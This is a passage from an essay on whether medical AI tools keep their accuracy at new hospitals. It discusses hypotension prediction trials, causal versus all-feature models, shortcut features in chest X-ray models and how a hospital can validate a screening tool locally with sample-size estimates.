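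Two small randomized trials from 2020 had conflicting results on whether the index helps. Wijnberge, Geerts and colleagues randomized 68 patients in Amsterdam (*Effect of a Machine Learning–Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension*). On a measure that combines how far blood pressure falls below 65 mm Hg with how long it stays there, the median was 0.10 mm Hg with the index and 0.44 mm Hg without it. Maheshwari, Shimada and colleagues randomized 214 patients (*Hypotension Prediction Index for Prevention of Hypotension during Moderate- to High-risk Noncardiac Surgery*). The median was 0.14 mm Hg in both groups, and about half of the alerts did not lead to treatment.

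Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated Due to Selection Bias*, examined how the index's developers had chosen their data. The developers compared the minutes before a fall in pressure with periods when mean pressure stayed above 75, which left out patients whose pressure hovered around 70 and then recovered. In such data, a pressure of 70 is always followed by a fall, so a model can appear to predict falls just by using the current pressure. Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues (2024), in *Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension*, then found that a simple alarm based on current mean pressure did about as well as the index.

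The developers, a team that included Edwards employees, replied by comparing the disputed way of selecting data with one that follows every patient forwards in time. *Comparison of Differences in Cohort (Forwards) and Case Control (Backwards) Methodological Approaches* (Davies, Sessler and colleagues, 2024) reported that the index performed similarly under both. This addresses the charge that selection inflated the index's accuracy, but it does not by itself show that the index gives anaesthetists much more information than the current pressure does.

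If the critics are right, the benefit to a hospital would probably depend on when its anaesthetists already treat falling blood pressure. Those who treat patients at a mean pressure of 72 mmHg would gain little from the index. Those who wait until 65 mmHg might gain more, though a cheaper alarm might help them just as much. But the index's dependence on current pressure cannot by itself explain why the trials disagreed, because both tested the same index. To explain that, researchers would have to compare the patients, the care the control groups received and how often anaesthetists acted on an alert.

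### Do models that rely on causes transport better?

Many machine learning researchers hope that some kinds of feature will be more reliable than others. Smoking causes lung cancer in every country, whereas the link between a hospital's metal token and pneumonia depends on who works there. A model that uses only causes of the outcome might therefore transport better. The theory assumes that the model includes all the direct causes and that they produce the outcome in the same way everywhere. Under these conditions, such a model has the smallest possible worst-case error, however much the frequency of the causes changes.

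Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested this idea on 16 prediction tasks, about half of them medical. Each task used a table of data about people and tested models on a group that was not in the training data. In the diabetes task, for example, the groups differed by race. The researchers used published research and expert advice to classify the features. They called a feature "causal" only if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences the feature. They called it "arguably causal" if an influence is plausible or might run both ways.

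| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Hospital readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease were *anti-causal*, meaning diabetes contributes to them.

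In all 16 tasks, models with every feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, on both familiar and new groups. The drop in accuracy from familiar to new groups was significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks. It was smaller with the causal features only in predicting death in hospital, where the model gave everyone the more common answer. Adding anti-causal features improved accuracy on new groups in all five tasks that had any, even though these features were almost useless alone. Methods designed to learn stable relationships did no better than ordinary models with the arguably causal features.

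The 16-out-of-16 result is weaker evidence against causal models than it appears. The strictly causal models often had very little information, and in seven tasks they essentially predicted the more common answer for everyone. In 15 tasks, models using the larger, arguably causal set of features had a loss of accuracy on new groups indistinguishable from that of models using all features. Nastl and Hardt tested no medical images, and they acknowledge that causal methods may do better on other kinds of data. They name two medical problems where earlier research suggests an advantage, including predicting hospital deaths after a change of record system.

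Their proposed explanation is that if two groups differ only by a covariate shift, as when hepatitis is more common in one region than in another, the best model for one is also the best for the other. Discarding features can then only lose information. Such shifts may be common in surveys and administrative records, but a hospital with a new scanner cannot assume that its data differ only in this way.

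### How large the change is

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, show with a simple model that both sides can be right. Their example is loosely based on skin cancer. The outcome depends on two causes and some random variation, and it produces two symptoms. One symptom looks the same in both populations, while the other shifts by an amount *t*, as the colour of a lesion might between people with different skin tones. The average squared errors in the new population are:

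- 1 for a model that uses only the causes
- 1/2 for a model that uses the causes and the stable symptom
- 1/3 + *t*²/9 for a model that uses everything

Each symptom is a noisy measurement of the outcome, so each one lowers the error when nothing has shifted. The model that uses all the features gives the unstable symptom a weight of one third. If that symptom shifts by *t*, every prediction shifts by *t*/3, which adds *t*²/9 to the squared error.

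| Shift in the unstable symptom (*t*) | Causes only | Causes and stable symptom | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.33 |

Using every feature works best when the shift is small, as in Nastl and Hardt's data, and worst when it is large. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) reports a similar pattern in a hypothetical lung-cancer example, where a model with causal constraints predicted worse on familiar data but better when the relationships between the features changed. The model that does well throughout Kostin and colleagues' table includes the stable symptom, which is an effect of the disease, not a cause. Nearly everything visible in a medical image is also an effect, so restricting an image-reading model to causes would leave it with almost nothing to use.

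To choose between the models, a hospital must know which symptom is stable and how far the other has shifted. Kostin and colleagues point out that no amount of data from the original setting can show whether a relationship will hold in the new one. A few local cases with known outcomes can help, and the number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the difference between the models' errors. Telling the last two models apart therefore takes about 15 times as many cases at *t* = 1 as at *t* = 3, so large shifts, though dangerous, are the easiest to notice.

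*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) offers a different reply to Nastl and Hardt. It argues that features which are not causes can help because they carry information about an unrecorded factor that affects both the other features and the outcome. Suppose that poverty raises the risk of a disease and also makes people visit a doctor less often, but the records do not include income. The same number of visits will then indicate different risks in rich and poor regions. Insurance type may not cause the disease, but it is a rough indicator of income, so including it helps to show what risk a given number of visits implies. In one of the paper's simulations, the outcome rose with a feature within every region, but a model trained on all the regions together learned that it fell. Adding a feature that reflected the hidden factor improved the model's predictions in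 new regions.

*When Shifts Happen*, a later conference presentation by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2026), reports the accuracy of several methods on new groups. Boosted decision trees reached 69.9% with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. For a standard neural network, the figures were 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%. The arguably causal features account for nearly all of the improvement, and adding the rest made little difference or slightly reduced accuracy. Reddy and colleagues' account is plausible, but insurance could mislead a model in a country where everyone has the same insurer, so their account gives a hospital no general rule for deciding which features to trust.

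### What the feature means in the new hospital

Knowing exactly which features a model uses would not be enough to predict its accuracy elsewhere. For example, a hypothetical pneumonia model might flag every image that shows signs of a bedside X-ray machine, and no others. Its sensitivity at any hospital would be the share of pneumonia patients there who have a bedside X-ray, and its specificity would be the share of patients without pneumonia who do not.

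| | Hospital that X-rays only its weakest patients at the bedside | Hospital that X-rays most patients at the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia X-rayed at the bedside | 80% | 90% |
| Other patients X-rayed at the bedside | 20% | 85% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 80% | 15% |

The model responds to the same property in both hospitals, but it is useful in one and nearly worthless in the other because the hospitals differ in who gets a bedside X-ray. No one could discover that difference by examining the model. If the second hospital's managers knew the reason behind the association, they would at least know what to check. They could ask how staff decide where to X-ray a patient, and count how many patients with and without pneumonia have a bedside X-ray.

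Features caused by the disease can have the same problem, as with the former miners whose dust scars resembled tuberculosis. Accuracy depends on how often a feature occurs among local patients with and without the disease, whether radiologists would consider it legitimate, like a shadow in the lungs, or spurious, like the trace of a bedside machine.

A feature can also predict a disease at every hospital without being useful to patients. Zech and colleagues warn about this in models for pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the space around the lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest tube, which shows up on many X-rays of the condition. A model that detects the tube might be accurate in any hospital that uses this treatment. But it would flag patients whose doctors had already found the problem and miss new arrivals in the emergency department, who don't have a tube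 yet. Someone who knows that the model relies on the tube can therefore see that the trial effect is likely to be close to zero, which they couldn't tell from its overall accuracy.

A model that estimates transfusion risk in surgery shows how well a tool with familiar inputs can work at new hospitals. Before an operation, hospitals often test a patient's blood to have matching blood ready. Many decide whom to test using a schedule based only on the type of operation. S-PATH (Surgical Personalized Anticipation of Transfusion Hazard) estimates the risk of transfusion from characteristics of both the patient and the operation. *Multicenter Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Surgical Transfusion Risk* reports how S-PATH performed, without local retraining, on 3,275,956 operations at 45 American hospitals in 2020 and 2021.

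S-PATH's median discrimination across the hospitals was 0.929, and the middle half of the hospitals fell between 0.915 and 0.946. The schedule's median was 0.857. With thresholds set to catch 96% of the patients who needed blood, S-PATH recommended testing 32.5% of patients at the median hospital, compared with 51.6% for the schedule. This is much better evidence of stable discrimination than there is for any of the image-reading models in this section.

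The named inputs may have contributed to this success. A hip replacement is much the same operation in Boston and Denver, and staff can check whether hospitals in both cities record it the same way. But the researchers did not compare S-PATH with an equally accurate opaque model, one whose users cannot say which properties of the input drive its outputs, so the study cannot show how much the familiar inputs mattered. Confidence in S-PATH comes mainly from the tests at 45 hospitals, and researchers could have run the same tests on an opaque model. All the hospitals were in the United States and belonged to the same research network, which may have made their records more alike than those of hospitals elsewhere. Whether a patient receives a transfusion also depends on the surgeon's decision, not only on medical need. If surgeons in another country give blood less readily, S-PATH could overstate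 the risk of transfusion there even if its inputs were identical and it still ranked patients well. The study also did not test whether doctors would follow the recommendations, or whether their patients would be as safe with fewer blood tests.

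## Can transport be justified without knowing those features?

The tests at 45 hospitals would be just as good a reason to trust S-PATH if nobody knew its inputs. Perhaps a hospital can therefore rely on any model's record and ignore its features. The opposite view rests on three premises:

1. A hospital is justified in expecting a result to carry over only if it has good reason to think that the conditions on which the result depends also hold there.
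2. For a model learned from data, those conditions involve every property of the input that changes the output and whose link to the disease varies between hospitals.
3. Nobody can check a condition without identifying it.

If all three are true, a hospital that can't say which features a model uses isn't justified in expecting the model's trial result to carry over.

Premise 1 restates Cartwright's point about support factors. Good evidence also supports Premise 2, including the network that recognized the hospital instead of the pneumonia. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) estimated each patient's probability of having a finding before the X-ray. When they matched and reweighted patients so that this probability no longer correlated with the diagnosis, the models' performance fell. The models' accuracy therefore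 depended on a link between patients' histories and diagnoses that may differ at another hospital.

### Evidence of mechanism

Few authors defend exactly this argument, but some hold similar views. According to *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would exclude opaque models from medicine altogether. The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson hold a more general view about medical evidence. As *A dilemma for the Russo–Williamson thesis* (Wilde, 2024) states it, medical researchers normally need to show both that two things are correlated and that some mechanism connects them before they can conclude that one causes the other.

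Russo and Williamson also think that evidence of a mechanism helps show that a causal relationship found in one population is stable across others. For example, if a drug blocks an enzyme that everyone has, doctors have some reason to expect it to work in countries that ran no trial. *On 'Stabilising' medical mechanisms, truth-makers and epistemic causality* (2012) draws on Cartwright to criticize this claim, objecting that Russo and Williamson refuse to understand mechanisms as capacities or powers. If a mechanism is only a more detailed set of regularities, someone still has to show that those regularities hold elsewhere.

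It is unclear what the Russo–Williamson thesis would require of an AI tool. Every program has a mechanism in the sense that it does fixed arithmetic on its input. Mia did the same arithmetic before and after the scanner upgrade in Aberdeen, so knowing this doesn't show that a result will be stable. A hospital would need to know which properties of the image affect the program's output. But the mechanism that helps the patient also includes the radiologist who looks again and the surgeon who operates. Staff can understand that part without knowing which image properties the program uses, so someone could accept the thesis and still reject the argument about features.

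Howick and colleagues raise several problems with using mechanisms to extrapolate. Researchers often understand a mechanism only partly, findings from a tightly controlled laboratory may not apply outside it, and mechanisms can behave paradoxically. Research on features has had similar problems. Kuhn and Buettner knew that staining affected their tissue models, but varying the stain in training recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. A mechanism can also be plausible but wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false.

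These problems show that knowing a mechanism is often not enough, but not that a hospital can do without that knowledge. Knowledge of the features could be both necessary and hard to get, and justified transport would then be rare. Howick himself accepts that mechanistic reasoning should count as evidence where its problems can be overcome. To refute the argument that knowing the features is necessary, a critic has to describe a way to justify transport without knowing them.

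### Justification by a record of success

*Reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A person with good eyesight can be justified in believing there is a tree ahead without knowing how eyes work. Similarly, doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, though it is still uncertain why it works.

Durán and Jongsma apply this view to medical AI under the name *computational reliabilism*. Suppose an opaque program calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff are justified in trusting a dose if the program is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Under the formal definition, a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has been lucky so far. This is a low standard, since a program could do better than an unreliable one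 and still be far too inaccurate for chemotherapy. A hospital would also have to decide how reliable the program needs to be.

Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- *Verification and validation* compare a system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- *Robustness analysis* examines whether a result reflects the core of a model or is an artefact of how someone built it.
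- A history of implementations records where similar methods have succeeded and failed.
- Expert knowledge includes the judgement of the doctors who use the system.

They also argue that attempts to make a model transparent only move the problem. If researchers fit a second, readable program to imitate the opaque one, doctors need a reason to believe the imitation is faithful. This is a fair objection to many heatmaps, some of which barely change when researchers randomize the network, but it is much weaker against direct experiments. Someone who brightens an image and gets a different score from the same model has learned something about that model without relying on a second program.

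It is also unclear how far Durán and Jongsma reject the argument for necessity. They introduce computational reliabilism as a view that does not require transparency, but later add transparency to the indicators and call it necessary, though not sufficient. *Transparent AI* (2021), a commentary on their article, also reads them as calling it necessary. In their *Response to our reviewers*, they say their commentators' most prominent worry concerned the merits of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency. The argument for necessity conflicts with a stronger form of reliabilism, which holds that a good enough record can justify trust by itself.

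Even a justified belief in a model's output may not justify acting on it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a program that warns that a premature baby may develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Two hospitals could therefore use equally reliable programs and get different trial effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between believing and acting in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They find some of the arguments compelling but still see reasons to fear opaque models. A later review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against opaque programs that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

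### The range of a record

A record of success depends on which settings are counted. Suppose a breast-screening AI has done well in 20 hospitals, and a hospital in Lyon wants to use it. The Lyon hospital is in Europe and has Hologic scanners that run software version 1.8. The AI may have an excellent record in European hospitals and with Hologic scanners, but none with version 1.8. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right description of the hospital the *generality problem*, and it is a well-known objection to reliabilism.

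The problem is especially serious for opaque models, because the right description depends on what the model responds to. People usually judge whether two hospitals are similar by what they can see. Before Mia's recall rate jumped in Aberdeen, a sensible person would have counted the two versions of the scanner software as the same setting, because their images looked almost identical. Durán and Jongsma concede that reliability varies between institutions, citing Watson for Oncology, a cancer care program whose reliability differed between the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

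A reliabilist could define the range by random sampling. If researchers picked 50 hospitals at random from a national list and tested the program in each, the results would apply to the list as a whole, whichever features the program responded to. But the results would only support a claim about the list, such as "the program does well in about 46 of every 50 hospitals". Doctors at the hospital in Lyon would still not know whether it does well there. Researchers also rarely choose test hospitals at random.

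Researchers can also discover the range from failures. Once they had linked Mia's extra flags to the scanner upgrade, every later user could define the range more accurately without knowing what Mia responds to, but someone first had to run Mia on the new images.

### Models with equal test scores

Developers have often measured a model's accuracy only on further cases from the hospitals that supplied its training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* why this accuracy may reveal little about how the model will perform in other settings. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on such cases.

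Suppose every pneumonia patient in the training hospital has both a cloudy patch on the lung and an X-ray taken at the bedside, and no other patient has either. A network that relies on the patch will then give the same answers on that hospital's images as one that relies on traces of the bedside machine. Both fit the data equally well, so which one training produces may depend on the random numbers used to start it. In a hospital that takes bedside X-rays of many patients without pneumonia, only the network that relies on the patch will work.

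Underspecified training can produce a good model on one run and a bad one on the next. A shortcut that improves accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the training data is a different problem. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they think are cancerous. The ink helps a network trained on such photographs classify them correctly, so retraining it with different random numbers would probably produce the same flaw.

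To test this, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their discrimination varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test set. There were 287 images from the new camera and 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test that accounted for this difference showed that the extra variation was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but markedly different calibration on the new one.

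The same experiment with ten skin-disease models gave weaker results. Accuracy on one skin type varied between models more than chance would suggest (p = 0.03), but D'Amour and colleagues tested four skin types, and at least one result this strong would occur by chance about one time in nine. The effect can be much larger for ordinary photographs. Fifty networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on standard images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

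These results are a strong reason not to rely on home accuracy alone. They also mean that a record applies to only one trained copy of a model. If a company retrains its model and gets the same test score, the new copy may behave differently on another hospital's camera. But the results don't show that a hospital must know which features a model uses. D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests*, which measure a model's performance in subgroups, on data from new instruments or after deliberate changes to the input. The researchers found the retinal models' differences by trying a new camera, without having to identify the features each model used.

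### Accuracy on the line

Other research suggests that home accuracy is more informative than this. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models on one dataset and tested each on new cases from the same source and on data from a different source. They converted the accuracies to positions on a bell curve, so that 50% became 0, 84% became 1 and 97.7% became 2. When they plotted accuracy on the different source against accuracy at home, the models in many comparisons fell almost exactly on a straight line. The models usually did worse on the data from the different source, but those that did best at home also did best there. The pattern held for very different kinds of model, which presumably did not all rely on the same features.

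Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why this happens. Suppose that in the new setting the typical images of the two classes are α times as far apart as before, and random variation is γ times as large. Then, approximately,

Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy at home)

where Φ⁻¹ is the conversion to the bell curve. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 97.7% accuracy at home will have about 92% elsewhere, and one with 84% will have about 76%.

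The theory also allows the new setting to change the images in other ways, but only in a random direction unrelated to the model. An image has so many dimensions that a random change will hardly affect the combination of pixels that a given model uses. The assumption that changes are random in this sense is doubtful in a hospital. If a network relies on the metal token in the corner of an X-ray, a hospital with different tokens changes the feature the network uses. To know that a change is unrelated to the model's features, a hospital must either know something about those features or test the model.

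Miller and colleagues also found a medical exception. They trained models to recognize breast cancer that had spread, using tissue slides from several hospitals, and tested them on slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from the training hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The variation remained when the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model. Training on artificially altered images reduced the variation but did not remove it.

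*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that errors in the data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can even reverse this relationship, so that the models that do better where they were trained do worse than the others elsewhere. This could matter for chest X-rays, because some large collections get their diagnoses by automatically searching radiologists' reports, which introduces errors.

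*STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) is the broadest recent test on medical images. It evaluated 44 chest X-ray models on the NIH images and four other collections. The table compares its results with those of Miller and colleagues. R² is the share of the variation between models that home performance accounts for, after the bell-curve conversion. For chest X-rays, R² is the square of the reported correlation, and performance means discrimination rather than accuracy.

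| New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| A second set of everyday photographs | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.98 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | Various | No clear line |
| Chest X-rays from Vietnam | 44 | 0.63 |
| Chest X-rays from Stanford | 44 | 0.62 |
| Chest X-rays from Boston | 44 | 0.69 |
| Chest X-rays labelled only for pneumonia | 44 | 0.20 |

Home performance is a useful guide for three of the X-ray collections, but it leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. The figure for pneumonia may be low partly because the home measure averaged many different findings. The 44 models also ranged from networks fully trained on X-rays to general-purpose networks with only a final layer fitted to X-rays. A correlation across such a mixed group may not help a hospital choose between two good models.

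*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (Zhang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares two Stanford-trained networks on images from Stanford and Boston. On the Stanford images, the first network was slightly better at detecting pneumothorax, with a discrimination of 0.935 against 0.914. On the Boston images, the second was better, with 0.836 against 0.810. This reversal could be due to chance, because the Stanford test had only 202 images and the confidence intervals overlap at both sites. Heatmaps suggest that the first network relied mainly on the upper right lung, but this evidence comes from a few dozen images at most.

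Mahbub and Biswas also propose a measure that uses neither the features nor any data from the new hospital. It compares how much a model's outputs differ between two X-rays of the same patient and between X-rays of different patients. If the average squared differences are 0.02 and 0.10, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 0.8. Models with higher scores tended to rank higher on the Vietnamese, Stanford and Boston images, with rank correlations of about 0.85. The score was about as good a guide as discrimination on the home data, and added some information beyond it. But a model that relies on traces of the X-ray machine could also score well, because its outputs will be consistent for a patient whose X-rays were all taken on the same machine.

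All these methods help more with choosing a model than with deciding whether to use one. A hospital that buys the best of 44 models still doesn't know whether the model's sensitivity there will be 90% or 60%. It could estimate this from Miller and colleagues' line, but only after someone had tested several other models in the same hospital to find where the line runs.

### Checking conditions without identifying them

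People often check conditions together even when they couldn't list them. An airline clerk can weigh a suitcase to find out whether its contents are too heavy without opening it. Premise 3 is true if it means that nobody can check unidentified conditions one at a time, but the argument for necessity depends on the stronger claim that nobody can check them at all.

Steel's idea of comparing two settings only at a late stage suggests how a hospital could do so. For a model's accuracy, the score is a stage through which every relevant difference must pass. Write S for the score, t for the threshold and D for the true diagnosis, with 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. In the target hospital,

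sensitivity = P′(S > t | D = 1)

specificity = P′(S ≤ t | D = 0)

where P′ is the probability among the hospital's own patients. Discrimination and calibration also depend only on how scores and diagnoses go together there. A new scanner, older patients or an unfamiliar metal token can make the model less accurate only by changing this relationship. A hospital that runs the model on a representative sample of its own cases with known diagnoses can therefore estimate the combined effect of every such difference, including those that nobody has thought of.

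For example, staff at the hospital where the bedside-X-ray model had a specificity of only 15% could discover this by comparing its flags with diagnoses, without knowing that the model responded to bedside machines. If they started from a complete list of features, they would have to count how often each one occurred in their ill and healthy patients and work out how the model combines them. This would give them the distribution of scores, which they could have measured directly with much less work.

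The comparison can also show how a model has failed. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports tests of two models on X-rays from other hospitals, using thresholds set on the NIH images. On the Stanford images, one model's sensitivity for oedema, or fluid in the lungs, fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. Its discrimination was above 0.82, so it still ranked patients fairly well, and a lower threshold should restore much of its sensitivity. For other findings, sensitivity rose. Comparing scores with diagnoses revealed this mixture, which would have been hard to predict from good performance at the original hospital or from a list of features.

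Premise 3 is therefore false for accuracy, at least where a hospital can obtain true diagnoses for a suitable sample of cases. A defender of the argument could correctly reply that such a hospital has measured accuracy again rather than transported it. This is the extrapolator's circle, since the new measurement makes the old accuracy figure redundant, but it is harmless here because running software on stored images is inexpensive and puts no patient at risk. The hospital still needs the original trial for evidence of how patients fare when staff use the tool, which it can't measure by running the software on stored images.

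Knowing the features is still useful when there are no local cases with known diagnoses, for example in a new clinic. It can also help a hospital decide which groups to examine separately, since an average over all patients can hide a failure in a small group.

### From accuracy to benefit

A difference between the trial and a new setting can affect how much patients benefit without acting through the model's score, because radiologists also look at the image. If a new scanner makes tumours easier to see, radiologists may find most of them unaided, so the tool would add little even if its scores were as accurate as in the trial.

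A hospital can partly deal with this by including its radiologists' past decisions in the comparison. Among the cancers in its stored scans that the radiologists missed at first, it can count how many the model flags. This count is an upper limit on how many of those cancers the flags could have helped the radiologists find, but it doesn't show how often they would have acted on the flags.

Radiologists' response to the tool might depend on whether they understand the model. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one. If radiologists in Lyon ignored flags without an explanation, an explanation would be a support factor there. Even so, the hospital would need to know how its radiologists behave, rather than which features the model uses. If the radiologists in the trial also had no explanation and the tool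 still helped, the trial would be evidence that people can benefit from an opaque model.

A comparison of scores with outcomes sometimes looks reassuring because nobody has acted on the scores yet. Researchers led by Rich Caruana studied a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It scored patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients, because doctors usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment protected them.

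Suppose that 5% of asthma patients with pneumonia die if they go to intensive care and 20% die if they stay on an ordinary ward. A second hospital, which also sends all of these patients to intensive care, tests the network on its past records. The network predicts a 5% risk for the asthma patients, and 5% of them died, so its predictions seem excellent. If the hospital then uses the network to decide who needs intensive care, asthma patients will stay on the ward and 20% of them will die.

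Someone who knew that the network treated asthma as a sign of low risk would probably have seen the danger. A randomized trial could also have revealed it without anyone examining the network's inputs, but only if the doctors in the trial followed the scores. If they had kept sending every asthma patient to intensive care, the trial would have found no harm to those patients, and a hospital whose doctors followed the scores could not have relied on that result.

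## How much can a hospital learn by testing the tool locally?

*Local validation* means measuring a tool's performance on a hospital's own cases. Many medical journals instead ask for *external validation*, in which researchers test a finished model on data from a place that supplied none of its training data. A hospital in Lyon might then have to rely on a test that used data collected in Leeds.

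### The case for testing everywhere

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues propose that every hospital test a model on its own data before using it and regularly afterwards. They object that researchers often do external validation on whatever data are available, rather than on data that resemble those of the hospitals that will use the model.

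One of their examples is a model from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, that warns staff about possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *All models are local* (2023), a longer version of the argument, Epic reported a discrimination of 0.73 to 0.83 based on three health systems, but later studies found 0.60 to 0.64. Epic announced that it would fit the next version to each hospital's patients.

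Youssef and colleagues expect such failures when a model uses "operational inputs", which reflect how staff deliver care. They would be puzzled if a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. Nigam Shah, one of the group, says in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022) that a model based on biology alone should work everywhere. The distinction is hard to apply to mammography because tumours are biological but a model's scores can also depend on the scanner, as when an upgrade in Aberdeen raised Mia's scores.

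A German study supports the case for local models. Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, trained models of the same design separately at three hospitals to predict delirium, sepsis and kidney injury. In live use, their average discrimination at discharge was 0.942, close to the 0.948 measured on past records. Models from the other hospitals averaged 0.863 on each hospital's live cases. Sun works for a health software company, Dedalus Healthcare, which may benefit from the conclusion that every hospital needs its own model. The close match between past and live results is encouraging for hospitals that want to test on stored records, although individual models matched less closely, and one delirium model fell from 0.853 on past records to 0.809 in live use.

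Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) argue in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* that working everywhere is often the wrong goal for a model. They imagine one that helps hospital A prevent outbreaks of a contagious bowel infection. Hospital B adopts it and gets poor results, because only hospital A has a policy of prescribing antibiotics sparingly. The poor results at B are no reason for A to stop using a model that works there.

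This example also shows why tests elsewhere are useful. The staff at hospital A might never have learned that their model depended on the antibiotic policy if hospital B had not tried it. Now they know to update the model if the policy ends. Futoma and colleagues want hospitals to understand how, when and why a model works, whereas Youssef and colleagues rely mainly on repeated measurement. A hospital that understands the dependence can act on the day the policy changes, while one that only measures has to wait until enough predictions have been wrong.

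A single external validation can also be useful to a whole country. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* describes an independent British test of two heart-disease risk scores. The test found that one of them, the Framingham score, was systematically miscalibrated and gave no net benefit at the treatment thresholds then in use. The same article warns that a validation on a small or unrepresentative sample can mislead. Steyerberg's *Validation in prediction research* recommends using large samples to study how performance varies between settings, which no hospital can do with its own data alone. *All models are local* therefore goes too far in suggesting that external validation may be unnecessary. If a model has failed at five of six hospitals, a small clinic has good reason not to test it again.

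Small clinics may be unable to test a tool locally. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a review of published studies, reports that rural sites often lack the infrastructure, staff and money to validate AI tools, and have too few patients to measure performance well. Youssef and colleagues argue, however, that even small amounts of local data can be valuable for adapting a model. How much data a hospital needs to test a model depends on what it wants to measure.

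### A silent test, step by step

Suppose the hospital in Lyon screens 10,000 women a year, 50 of whom have breast cancer. It could test a screening tool in four steps:

1. Run the tool in *silent mode*, so that it scores every examination but the radiologists do not see the results.
2. Compare the scores and flag rates from each scanner and software version.
3. Set a provisional threshold for each scanner, based on how many women the hospital can afford to recall or send to a second reader.
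4. Compare the flags with diagnoses as these arrive, and revise the thresholds.

The sample has to represent the patients the hospital will use the tool on, as *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) advises. If Lyon tested the tool only on women referred with a lump, it would learn little about how the tool performs in screening.

The first three steps need no diagnoses, so the hospital can complete them quickly. The fourth is slow because cancer is rare. To estimate a proportion *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs approximately

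n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

cases of the relevant kind. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of five percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 women with cancer. At five cancers per 1,000 women, Lyon would have to screen about 49,000 women to find them.

| What Lyon wants to estimate | Cases it needs | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| A flag rate of 10% on one scanner, to within 2 points | 865 women | 1 month |
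| A specificity of 95%, to within 1 point | 1,825 healthy women | 10 weeks |
| A sensitivity of 80%, to within 10 points | 62 women with cancer | 15 months |
| A sensitivity of 80%, to within 5 points | 246 women with cancer | 5 years |

The times apply only if all of Lyon's examinations count towards the estimate. If the hospital uses two makes of scanner equally and wants a separate estimate for each make, each estimate takes twice as long.

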